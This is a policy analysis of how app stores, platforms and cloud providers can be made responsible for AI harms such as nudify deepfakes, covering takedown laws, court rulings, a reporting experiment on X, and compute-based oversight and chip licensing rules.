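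That condition probably weakened Kamp's case. A store can test whether an app makes fake nude images of people, but it can't tell by testing DeepSeek whether Chinese law protects a German user's data well enough. Apple and Google had Kamp's findings, which deserved considerable weight, but no court had confirmed them. A binding order from a regulator, which DeepSeek could appeal, would have given the stores a clearer duty.

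Even if the stores had complied, Germans could still have opened DeepSeek in a browser, or used its open-weight models through other companies or on their own computers. Switching to the open-weight models would have been a good outcome for this complaint, because a model running in Germany doesn't have to send anything to China, but it would be a much worse outcome if the harm came from the model itself.

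### The TikTok law

The US Congress passed its law on TikTok because it was worried that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data from the app, or influence what they saw, through its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Although the law was not a response to AI harm, it is relevant here because it put heavy penalties on app stores and hosts, and none on users.

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, passed in April 2024, gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, no company could distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States through an app store or by hosting it. A company that violated the ban faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result.

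A store that supplied an update to one million people could therefore owe $5 billion. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, so a company that served all of them could theoretically owe up to $850 billion. By comparison, the minimum for the nudify apps in San Francisco's letters might be $325,000.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. TikTok shut down its American service on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed the app. President-elect Donald Trump said the next day that he would delay the law and that companies helping TikTok would not be liable. TikTok's hosts helped it come back within hours, although the law was by then in force.

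Apple and Google waited almost four weeks to restore TikTok. Trump ordered the attorney general on taking office not to enforce the law for 75 days, but the stores acted only on 13 February, after the Justice Department assured them by letter that they would not face penalties. They had good reason to be careful, since a later government could have tried to sue them over the same conduct. In the meantime, TikTok had begun offering its Android app from its own website, but American iPhone users had no comparable option.

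Trump extended the delay repeatedly until January 2026, when ByteDance completed a deal that transferred control of the American business to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors. The law probably helped bring about that deal, but the deal took a year longer than Congress had allowed.

A large enough penalty can evidently make a store remove one of the world's most popular apps before anyone goes to court. But it also gives whoever enforces the law much power over the store. For a year, American companies distributed TikTok in apparent violation of a valid law because the president promised not to punish them. That left them dependent on his goodwill. A president could use the same power to excuse a harmful AI app whose owner was a political ally.

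The law also covered hosts, so it reached further than a store ban. TikTok's existing users could have kept the app after the stores removed it, as DeepSeek's users did in South Korea. Without American hosts, TikTok would have found it much harder to serve them through the app or a browser.

### When a store's threat is credible

A developer is more likely to give in if it would lose a lot of money or users by leaving the store and believes the store will act. Suppose an AI app earns $100 million a year through a store, and 70% of that business would move to the developer's website after a removal. The developer would lose $30 million a year. If it expects only a 10% chance of removal, its expected loss is $3 million a year, so on financial grounds alone it would resist any safety change that cost more than that.

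Grok was also available on its website and inside X, so losing its iPhone app would not have shut it down. But Apple could also have removed X, and not all of X's users would have switched to a browser. That risk may explain why the developers kept submitting changes. DeepSeek presumably had less to lose in Germany, since its chatbot was free and its website would still have worked.

Apple has removed a very popular app when its own revenue was at stake, but the removal led to years of expensive litigation over competition law. In August 2020, Apple removed the game Fortnite within hours after its developer, Epic Games, added a payment option that avoided Apple's commission. Epic sued the same day.

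Apple faced a similar risk with Grok. Musk's companies had sued Apple in 2025, accusing it of suppressing apps like Grok in its store (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*), and moved to drop the case only in September 2026. If Apple had removed Grok in January 2026, Musk's lawyers could have cited the removal as further evidence. Apple would have had a good answer, because Grok had broken its published rules, but it would have had to defend it in court.

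Competition law also gives Apple a reason to act. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators argued that ignoring Grok would undermine the stores' claims "in public and in court" that they are safer than direct downloads. If Apple wants judges to accept safety as a justification for controlling iPhone apps, it has to enforce its safety rules against large developers too.

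Political pressure can also lead a store to remove an app or to keep it. The senators complained that Apple and Google had been much quicker to remove apps that let users report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. Removing X would have meant confronting Musk and probably some of his political supporters. Apple avoided much of that risk by making its threat in private, but as a result users and regulators could not judge whether it had asked for enough.

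## What have liability and takedown duties on platforms achieved?

Takedown duties have led nearly every large platform to give victims of intimate-image abuse a way to complain, but there is little evidence yet that platforms remove the images faster. American platforms had almost no such duty until May 2026, when the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules took effect. Britain, the European Union and India have broader laws, but the main British and EU fines so far have been for other failings.

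### Section 230 and images a platform makes itself

Section 230 bars American courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information somebody else provided. If a man posts a fake nude of a colleague, she can sue him, but a court will normally dismiss her claim against the platform, even if the platform knew about the picture and left it up.

The immunity has exceptions, including federal crimes, some sex-trafficking claims and intellectual property. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the intellectual property exception led many victims to file copyright complaints instead of privacy complaints. A woman who took the original photograph herself usually owns the copyright, and a platform that ignores a copyright notice can lose its safe harbour. But she has no copyright claim if somebody else took the photograph. When she does file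 a notice, the platform passes her name and address to the person who posted the image.

A platform's liability is less clear when its own AI makes the picture. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for other people's information, and anyone who helps create or develop information counts as a provider of it. When Grok undressed a woman, the user supplied a photograph and a short instruction, and the company's model drew the naked body. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI output of this kind goes beyond selecting or arranging what others wrote, and so might not be protected. Section 230's two original sponsors have also said it does not cover generative AI.

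A company can claim immunity by arguing that the user chose the victim and asked for the nudity, and that the model was a neutral tool, like a word processor. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. An image model generates the nudity that causes the harm, whereas a word processor adds nothing to a libel that someone types into it. The immunity defence therefore looks weak for nudify tools and somewhat stronger for a chatbot that only repeats a user's false statement. The Supreme Court does not appear to have settled whether immunity applies in these cases.

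If a platform lost immunity for making an image, that would not affect the other platforms where people repost it. Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design, and Sherman points to a $17 billion settlement that state attorneys general reached with Meta in August 2026. But that case concerned social media addiction, and a lawsuit that takes years is not much use to someone who needs a picture removed this week.

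### What each law requires

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. It made publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, for which Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports a first sentence of 15 years. Platforms had a further year to prepare for the removal duty, which works as follows:

1. The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a written request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists the four things it must contain: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details.
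2. The platform decides whether the request is valid. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, whether real or AI-made, but a fake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image.
3. If the request is valid, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about.
4. If the platform fails, the victim can complain to the FTC, which can seek penalties. The Act does not let the victim sue the platform.

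The duty applies to websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content, but not to internet access providers or email services. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million. California already had a removal law for sexual deepfakes, but it gave social media platforms 30 days, according to Willkie (2025).

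The Act's definition of an intimate image excludes much of what Grok produced in January 2026. A picture of a woman in a bikini or underwear normally shows neither nudity nor a sexual act, so X would not have had to remove it, however humiliating she found it.

Laws elsewhere cover more kinds of content, and they differ greatly in how much time they allow.

| Law | Who may complain | What the platform must remove | Deadline | Main penalty |
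|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person shown, or their representative | Intimate images published without consent, and known identical copies | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone | Content that breaks EU or national law | None fixed, but the platform must decide promptly | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Users and people the content affects | Illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent | "Swiftly", once the platform knows | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
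| India's 2026 rules | The person shown, or someone acting for them | Nude or sexual images, including altered ones | 2 hours | Loss of safe harbour |

The Digital Services Act gives the person who posted the material more protection than the American law does. A platform must tell them why it removed the material. All but the smallest platforms must also allow an appeal and suspend people who often submit plainly unfounded complaints.

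Britain's law mainly regulates platforms' systems. A platform must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it, and Ofcom judges those steps rather than individual images. In February 2026 the British government said it would also introduce a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images.

India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, set the shortest deadlines. They cut the deadline for acting on complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two, and the deadline for obeying a removal order from a court or the government from 36 hours to three. They also require services to label synthetic media, large social networks to ask users to declare it, and services that offer AI tools to take technical steps to stop people making sexual images of others without consent. A platform that doesn't comply can become liable for what its users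 post. Nobody seems to have published removal times under these rules, so it isn't clear how many platforms meet the two-hour deadline.

### Fifty fake nudes on X

The best evidence that a legal duty changes how a platform behaves comes from an experiment run before the American law existed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to create nude pictures of five fictional women. They checked that the faces matched no real person, then posted the five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, 50 posts in all. Posing as the women, they reported 25 posts as copyright violations and 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity.

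| | Reported as copyright violations | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | None removed |
| Accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No action |

The messages in the two sets of reports were as similar as the forms allowed. The researchers conclude that X acted on the copyright reports because federal law backed them, and ignored the others because they were backed only by X's own policy.

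Other explanations are possible. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have. But X never replied to those reports, though it did ask for more information when a copyright notice was too brief. The pictures also averaged only eight views each, so X may have given them low priority, but this would apply equally to both groups. More seriously, X removed all the copies of a given woman's picture within minutes, so the 25 copyright removals may reflect only about five separate decisions. The contrast is still too large to be an accident, although it applies to one platform in 2024.

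X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement, although the claims were probably invalid. The women pictured did not exist, their street addresses were random, and American law generally gives no copyright to a picture that an AI made without a human author. The experiment therefore shows that legal pressure gets posts removed quickly, but also that a platform under such pressure may check very little.

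X has since added a way to report content under the new Act, according to The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*. In the week before the May deadline, Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms and found a suitable way to report on all but Apple's App Store. It did not test whether anybody acted on the reports. Bluesky required people to log in before reporting anything. Other research found that advertisements for paid removal services could push the official forms down the search results.

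Nobody appears to have repeated the X experiment since May. Its lead author, Qiwei Li, told Hindi that the Act might correct the platform's failure but leaves victims to search for the images, report them, and start again when they reappear (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

### Slow websites and repeat uploads

Copyright notices work much less well on the rest of the internet than on X. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li and colleagues followed 70,502 links reported in copyright notices about intimate images. Websites removed only 4% within 48 hours, and more than half were still accessible after 60 days. The study judged removal by whether each web address still worked, so it may have missed cases in which a site deleted the picture but kept the page, but the difference from X is still very large.

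This is partly because smaller sites, not the large platforms, received most of the reports. Many of these sites are outside the United States, where an American notice has little force. Most of the notices came from performers whose commercial material others had copied, so the figures may not reflect what happens to ordinary victims. But they suggest that a 48-hour rule will work best on big American companies with lawyers and money, and worst on the sites that specialise in this material.

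Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found something similar on three forums where people share sexual deepfakes. They tracked weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, a period in which Congress passed the Act. Posting did not fall, and they saw no evidence that the forums were removing anything. Their data end almost eight months before the removal duty began, so the study shows only that the prospect of the law did not deter these sites.

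In trial runs on X, Li and colleagues found that when they reported one copy of an image, X left up the others, even those on the same account. The Act now requires platforms to look for known identical copies. They can do this by hashing, which turns each image into a short digital fingerprint that can be compared with those of new uploads. Indicator quotes Meta as saying it already uses hashing to find copies and block new ones.

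Hashing works well against reposts of the same file, but an edited version may get through. AI makes this worse because a harasser can generate a new picture of the same woman faster than she can report the old one. The new picture isn't an identical copy, so she has to send another takedown request.

### What regulators have done so far

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It also sent warning letters to 12 unnamed nudify websites because they had no process for requesting removal (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). The FTC gave each site 48 hours to contact it to discuss a plan to comply. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) calls the letters a warning shot.

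The letters may be useful against sites that publish their users' pictures. But many nudify sites deliver a picture only to the person who asked for it, and a victim who has never seen the picture can't request its removal. Such a site could add a complaint form and keep making images.

In September the FTC was still explaining how to report a platform that misses the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a case against any platform under the Act. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of an announced case doesn't mean that platforms are complying or that the FTC has lost interest.

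Ofcom has issued more penalties. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, a nudify company, £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for not answering Ofcom's questions, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. It then fined several pornography companies much more. In February 2026 it fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million over age checks, plus £50,000 for not responding to a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). In July it fined the company behind fapello.com £630,000 in total, and in September it fined another provider £730,000.

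These fines punished companies for letting children see pornography, not for making or keeping sexual images of people who had not consented. Itai Tech's site is no longer accessible from Britain, and fapello.com also blocked British users. That keeps most British children away from the sites, which is the purpose of the age-check rule. But someone in another country can still upload a photograph of a British woman to a nudify site that blocks only British visitors.

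In September, Ofcom said that a file-sharing service had agreed to better protections against child sexual abuse material, a result closer to the purpose of a takedown duty. If a company refuses to cooperate, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw, or to make internet providers block the site.

European enforcement of the Digital Services Act also began with issues other than AI harms. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate record of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The Commission began investigating Grok only the following month.

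### When does a service aid its users' wrongs?

Where no statute imposes a duty, a victim can argue that the intermediary helped the wrongdoer. Two Supreme Court decisions have made that argument very hard to win against companies that offer ordinary services to everyone.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim against Twitter, Facebook and Google by the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The family argued that the companies had aided the terrorist group Islamic State by letting its supporters use their services and by recommending its material through their algorithms. The companies knew in general that the group was using their services, but the Court held that aiding a wrong requires conscious and culpable participation in it. The companies had treated the group's supporters like any other users, and failing to remove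 them was not enough. The Court compared the platforms to phone and internet companies, which people do not normally blame for crimes that customers plan by phone or email. It left open whether a company could be liable for more direct or deliberate help.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, went further because the internet provider Cox knew about particular customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, Cox received at least 163,148 copyright notices in two years and cut off 32 subscribers. A jury ordered it to pay music companies $1 billion.

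The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, a company now contributes to copyright infringement only if it intends the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company encouraged people to infringe or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to serve the customer is not enough.

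Neither case is about deepfakes or fraud, but both rely on general principles of responsibility for other people's wrongs, so courts will probably look to them in AI cases. If they do, different intermediaries would be in quite different positions:

- A phone company that merely carries a scam call would have little to fear from the victim. Its real exposure comes from the FCC's rules, which the decisions don't affect.
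- A cloud provider that rents processors to a nudify company would probably be safe too, even after complaints, because processors have countless lawful uses. A host that advertises that it ignores complaints would be in more danger.
- An app store is harder to place. Its payment processing and share of sales go beyond passive carriage, which helps San Francisco's aiding-and-abetting claim, but Apple and Google can reply that they offer the same services to every developer. The city relies partly on California law, which state courts can interpret differently.
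- A company that sells an app for undressing people has the weakest defence, because it built and advertised the service for that purpose.

How a company charges may also affect its liability. A separate rule makes a company liable for copyright infringement that it profits from directly and could have stopped. A lower court cleared Cox under that rule because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did. An app store that takes a share of each sale could not use that defense.

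These decisions move American law away from liability based on knowledge and towards immunity, except where Congress, a state or a regulator has created a specific duty. This makes statutes such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act more important and could weaken the copyright notices that worked well on X. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the copyright takedown rules. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most companies to keep following them for extra protection. That seems likely for large platforms, which already have the staff and software, and less likely for small hosts that were slow to respond even before the decision.

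### Do short deadlines remove lawful speech?

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. A platform has 48 hours to act, faces a large fine if it wrongly leaves an image up, and is immune if it wrongly takes one down in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that, unlike copyright law, the Act has no process for the person who posted an image to contest its removal or get it restored. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that the Act also doesn't punish bad-faith complaints.

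This is a stronger version of Hamdani's argument about hosts that pay for harm but don't share in the value of lawful material. Suppose a post earns a platform ten cents, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the FTC will penalise the platform for ignoring a given valid request. The expected penalty for ignoring a valid request is about $53. The platform would save money by removing the post even if it thought the complaint had only about a 1 in 500 chance of being valid, and it would also save the cost of having someone check.

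Pfefferkorn worries most about trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech. President Trump gave critics some reason to worry about political speech when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". She also expects uneven enforcement, with X facing little consequence because it is close to the administration. If she is right, platforms with weaker political ties would have the most reason to remove too much.

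The main reply is that delay does serious harm. Li and colleagues cite research that online attention to new content peaks within about 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the 48-hour deadline may act after most viewers have seen the image. If a platform mistakenly removes a sex worker's lawful picture, she may lose income, but she can usually post it again, while a victim can't make people forget what they saw. The Act also covers a narrow category of images, most of which are easier to recognise than a libel or a misleading political claim, although a platform can't tell from the picture whether the person consented.

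Some victims' advocates have the opposite worry, that platforms decide in secret and will leave too many images up, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026). Branum (2025) argues in *Platforms Must Do More Than The Bare Minimum* that the Act's ambiguous wording gives companies wide latitude. Both problems can exist at once, since a large platform may remove nearly everything that people report through its official form while a small forum ignores every request.

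Evidence on false complaints is poor. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) that about 28% of the copyright notices in a large sample were of questionable validity, and that about 4% targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work. But companies' software had generated most of those notices. A person reporting a nude picture of herself has less reason to file a false complaint, although a hostile stranger could use the same form. X removed all 25 pictures in the experiment, which suggests that such a stranger would often succeed.

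An appeal would reduce this risk with little harm to victims if the image stayed offline while the platform considered it. Congress could copy the European rules that require platforms to explain removals and to suspend people who repeatedly make unfounded complaints. Techdirt also asks platforms to publish how they handle requests under the Act. If platforms reported how many requests they receive and reject, how long removal takes and how often users dispute it, researchers could estimate how many victims the law helps and how many lawful pictures it removes. These measures would be less effective at fixing a two-hour deadline like India's, because few platforms could have a person look at each complaint in time.

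## Can cloud providers know what their customers do with AI computing power?

Cloud providers can usually recognise a customer who is training a very large AI model, because the job occupies thousands of processors for weeks. They generally can't tell what the customer will use the model for, and they can't distinguish a small harmful job, such as making a sexual deepfake, from ordinary work. A check at the cloud could in principle stop a harmful project before it produces anything, whereas a takedown duty begins only once an image exists. American officials have proposed making cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but that rule has never taken effect. Since 19 November 2026 they have instead required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

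### The identity checks that Commerce proposed

President Trump signed the first order on cloud customers on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It concerned foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack and then moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of foreign customers. Under President Biden's order on AI, signed in October 2023, providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check identities too.

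Commerce's export-control agency combined the two orders in a proposed rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). An American provider would have had to do the following:

1. Find out whether each applicant, and everyone who ultimately owned or controlled it, was American. If they all were, the remaining steps did not apply.
2. Collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number, and the internet addresses from which they used the account, with dates and times.
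3. Collect the same details about beneficial owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it.
4. Verify these details well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, and decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account that failed.
5. Keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

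Providers could choose their own methods of verification. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

A provider that sells through a reseller may know only the reseller, so resellers needed separate rules. Each foreign reseller would have needed its own programme for identifying customers, and the American provider would have had to give Commerce a copy within ten days of being asked. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

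A provider would also have had to report any deal it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks, such as by finding software flaws. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed the existence of the training run. Commerce's definition of knowledge included wilfully avoiding the facts, so a provider could not have protected itself by declining to ask. Commerce planned to publish the technical criteria for which models counted separately. Biden's order had used a threshold of 10^26 operations (simple calculations such as additions or multiplications).

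The proposal does not appear to have become final. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the presidential instructions behind the training reports and the reseller checks. His own 2021 order appears to remain in force, so Commerce could still require identity checks on foreign customers. For now, American cloud providers must obey sanctions and export controls but have no general duty to verify their customers' identities.

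### Checking only the largest customers

Commerce's proposal would have covered every foreign customer, including those who rented a small server for a few dollars a month. Three months earlier, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had proposed covering only customers who used about as much computing power as the most advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. But that scheme could cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

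These few customers would face checks like those a bank makes on a risky client. The provider would collect the names of directors and board members, and the owners' birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would compare these details with official registers and ask what the customer wanted the computing power for. It would report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile, such as one with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

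The provider would measure usage by counting processor-hours, which it already does for billing. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access.

They argue that governments can control a rental much more precisely than a sale. Once a chip leaves the country, the seller can't take it back or limit what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider can end a rental at any time. They therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds, which they expected to push Chinese companies towards their own chips or other suppliers, where American officials would see less of the companies' activity. This is a good argument if officials would act on what they saw, but it is weaker if a customer can finish training a dangerous model before anyone decides to intervene.

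Banking history suggests that such a duty would also need early enforcement. From 1972 until 1985, American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports.

In a longer study, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave providers four roles:

- As securers, they would protect customers' models from theft.
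- As record keepers, they would store information about who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they would confirm customers' identities and check some of what customers said about their work.
- As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

Providers already keep detailed records and close customers' accounts, so those parts of the scheme are realistic. The security role is harder. Heim and colleagues think that good commercial security can stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not government-backed hackers.

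Some providers would also have a reason to protect the customers they were supposed to check. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which use their clouds. Heim and colleagues say that such ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. Phone carriers have a similar conflict of interest when they earn money from suspicious calls, but they don't usually own a stake in the companies making them.

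### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Cloud contracts normally stop providers from looking at a customer's code or data, but providers get a lot of other information from running a data centre. The table draws on Heim and colleagues' survey of what providers collect.

| What the provider can observe | What it reveals | Whether a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details and internet addresses | Who appears to be renting the machines | Yes, with false details or a front company |
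| Type and number of processors, and hours rented | The most computing power the customer could have used | Hardly at all, because the provider assigns the machines |
| Electricity use and traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working together on one job | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| How hard each processor and its memory are working | Whether the job looks like training or like running a finished model | Partly, again at some cost in speed |
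| Code, data and the model itself | What the customer is actually making | The provider normally doesn't look |

Training a leading model in 2024 had a fairly distinctive pattern. Tens of thousands of processors worked at a steady rate, exchanged data with each other in regular patterns, and communicated little with the outside internet. A finished model that serves the public differs because it keeps receiving requests from outside.

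Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one set of experiments cited by Heim and colleagues, researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs to tell apart ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on standard software. Commercial cloud customers are more varied, and some would try to hide what they were doing. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that classified 1,000 large jobs a year would get about 50 wrong, and an error could mean reporting an innocent company to the government. The software is therefore better suited to choosing which customers to question than to deciding which to report.

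A provider might eventually learn more without reading the customer's data. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a sealed area where a customer can run a job and produce proof of particular facts about it, such as that it completed a safety test. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this technique, called confidential computing, for this purpose in commercial data centres. It could also make oversight harder, because it is designed to hide everything from the provider except the facts the customer chooses to prove.

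### Why a training run is visible and a deepfake is not

Suppose a processor can perform 10^15 operations per second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity on average. For a run of 10^26 operations, the processor time is

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

or about 69 million processor-hours. A cluster of 100,000 processors would take 29 days. The table shows the same calculation for smaller jobs, with an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour.

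| Operations | Processor time | Processors needed to finish in 30 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million hours | 96,000 | $139 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million hours | 9,600 | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 690,000 hours | 960 | $1.4 million |
| 2 × 10^15 (one deepfake image) | 5 seconds | 1 | Less than one cent |

With the assumptions here, about 32,000 processors could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues give a larger figure of about 60,000 H100s at 34% use for the same period. No provider could overlook an order of either size. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually have to negotiate purchases this large with a sales team, well before the work starts.

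A deepfake leaves no such trace. The table assumes five seconds per image, but the exact time hardly matters, because a run of 10^26 operations uses as much computing power as 50 billion such images. A nudify service that made a million images a day would need only about 58 processors, and it would look to the provider like any other image generator. The provider might learn what the service does from a complaint, as a web host might, but not from measuring the customer's use of computing power.

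Cloud providers mostly can't see cyberattacks either, because a hacker may need only a few cheap servers to send stolen data through or to control other people's machines. Identity checks could help investigators after such an attack, much as tracing a phone call does, but usage thresholds would not. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would also miss smaller specialised models that could help people design chemical weapons or carry out targeted cyberattacks, and they would leave those risks to other safeguards.

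### How many powerful models does a threshold of 10^26 catch?

A computing threshold works only if the most capable models also use the most computing power. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. These included some that advanced the frontier, which is a strong reason to doubt that 10^26 is the right threshold. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

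The 2024 proposal would not have covered Anthropic, because it is an American company. But an equally efficient foreign developer could have trained a comparable model on an American cloud without reaching 10^26 operations. A reporting rule with that threshold would have missed most of 2026's Claude models, even if their developer had hidden nothing.

Egan and Heim expected something like this and recommended regular reviews of the threshold. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The threshold would have to fall by a factor of nine to cover it. A run of 10^25 operations still costs millions of dollars and occupies thousands of processors, so a provider could easily detect it. But a lower threshold would also cover many more customers whose models were no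 longer unusual, making the checks less like a bank's scrutiny of a few risky clients.

Counting all the computing power a customer uses, not just the final training run, would help somewhat. Egan and Heim note that experiments and revisions can bring a developer's total to two to four times what the final run needs. A limit of 10^26 on the total could therefore apply to a final run of 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25.

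Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude had typically been too high. This supports keeping providers' records even if the threshold is wrong, because a bill for processor-hours is much better evidence than an outsider's guess. A regulator could use those records to find the biggest developers and then test their models directly.

### The licensing rule of November 2026

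The rule now in force controls chips according to who will use them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way. The Bureau issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

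Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a company to get a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain foreign customers. The rule covers customers that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and it counts linked data centres together.

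"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. Under American export rules, TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The example processor above performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 16,000. About 750 of these processors would reach the threshold. At 40% use, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

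The licensing rule therefore covers customers far smaller than those that Biden's order would have required in a training report. It also avoids the problem Kaplan's statement raises, because it depends on how much hardware a Chinese company can use, not on the size of any one training run. The disadvantage is that it also covers ordinary business. A Chinese retailer that used 800 such processors to recommend products would count the same as a laboratory training a new model.

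Operators already supplying this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements significant but contestable, so some of these issues may end up in court.

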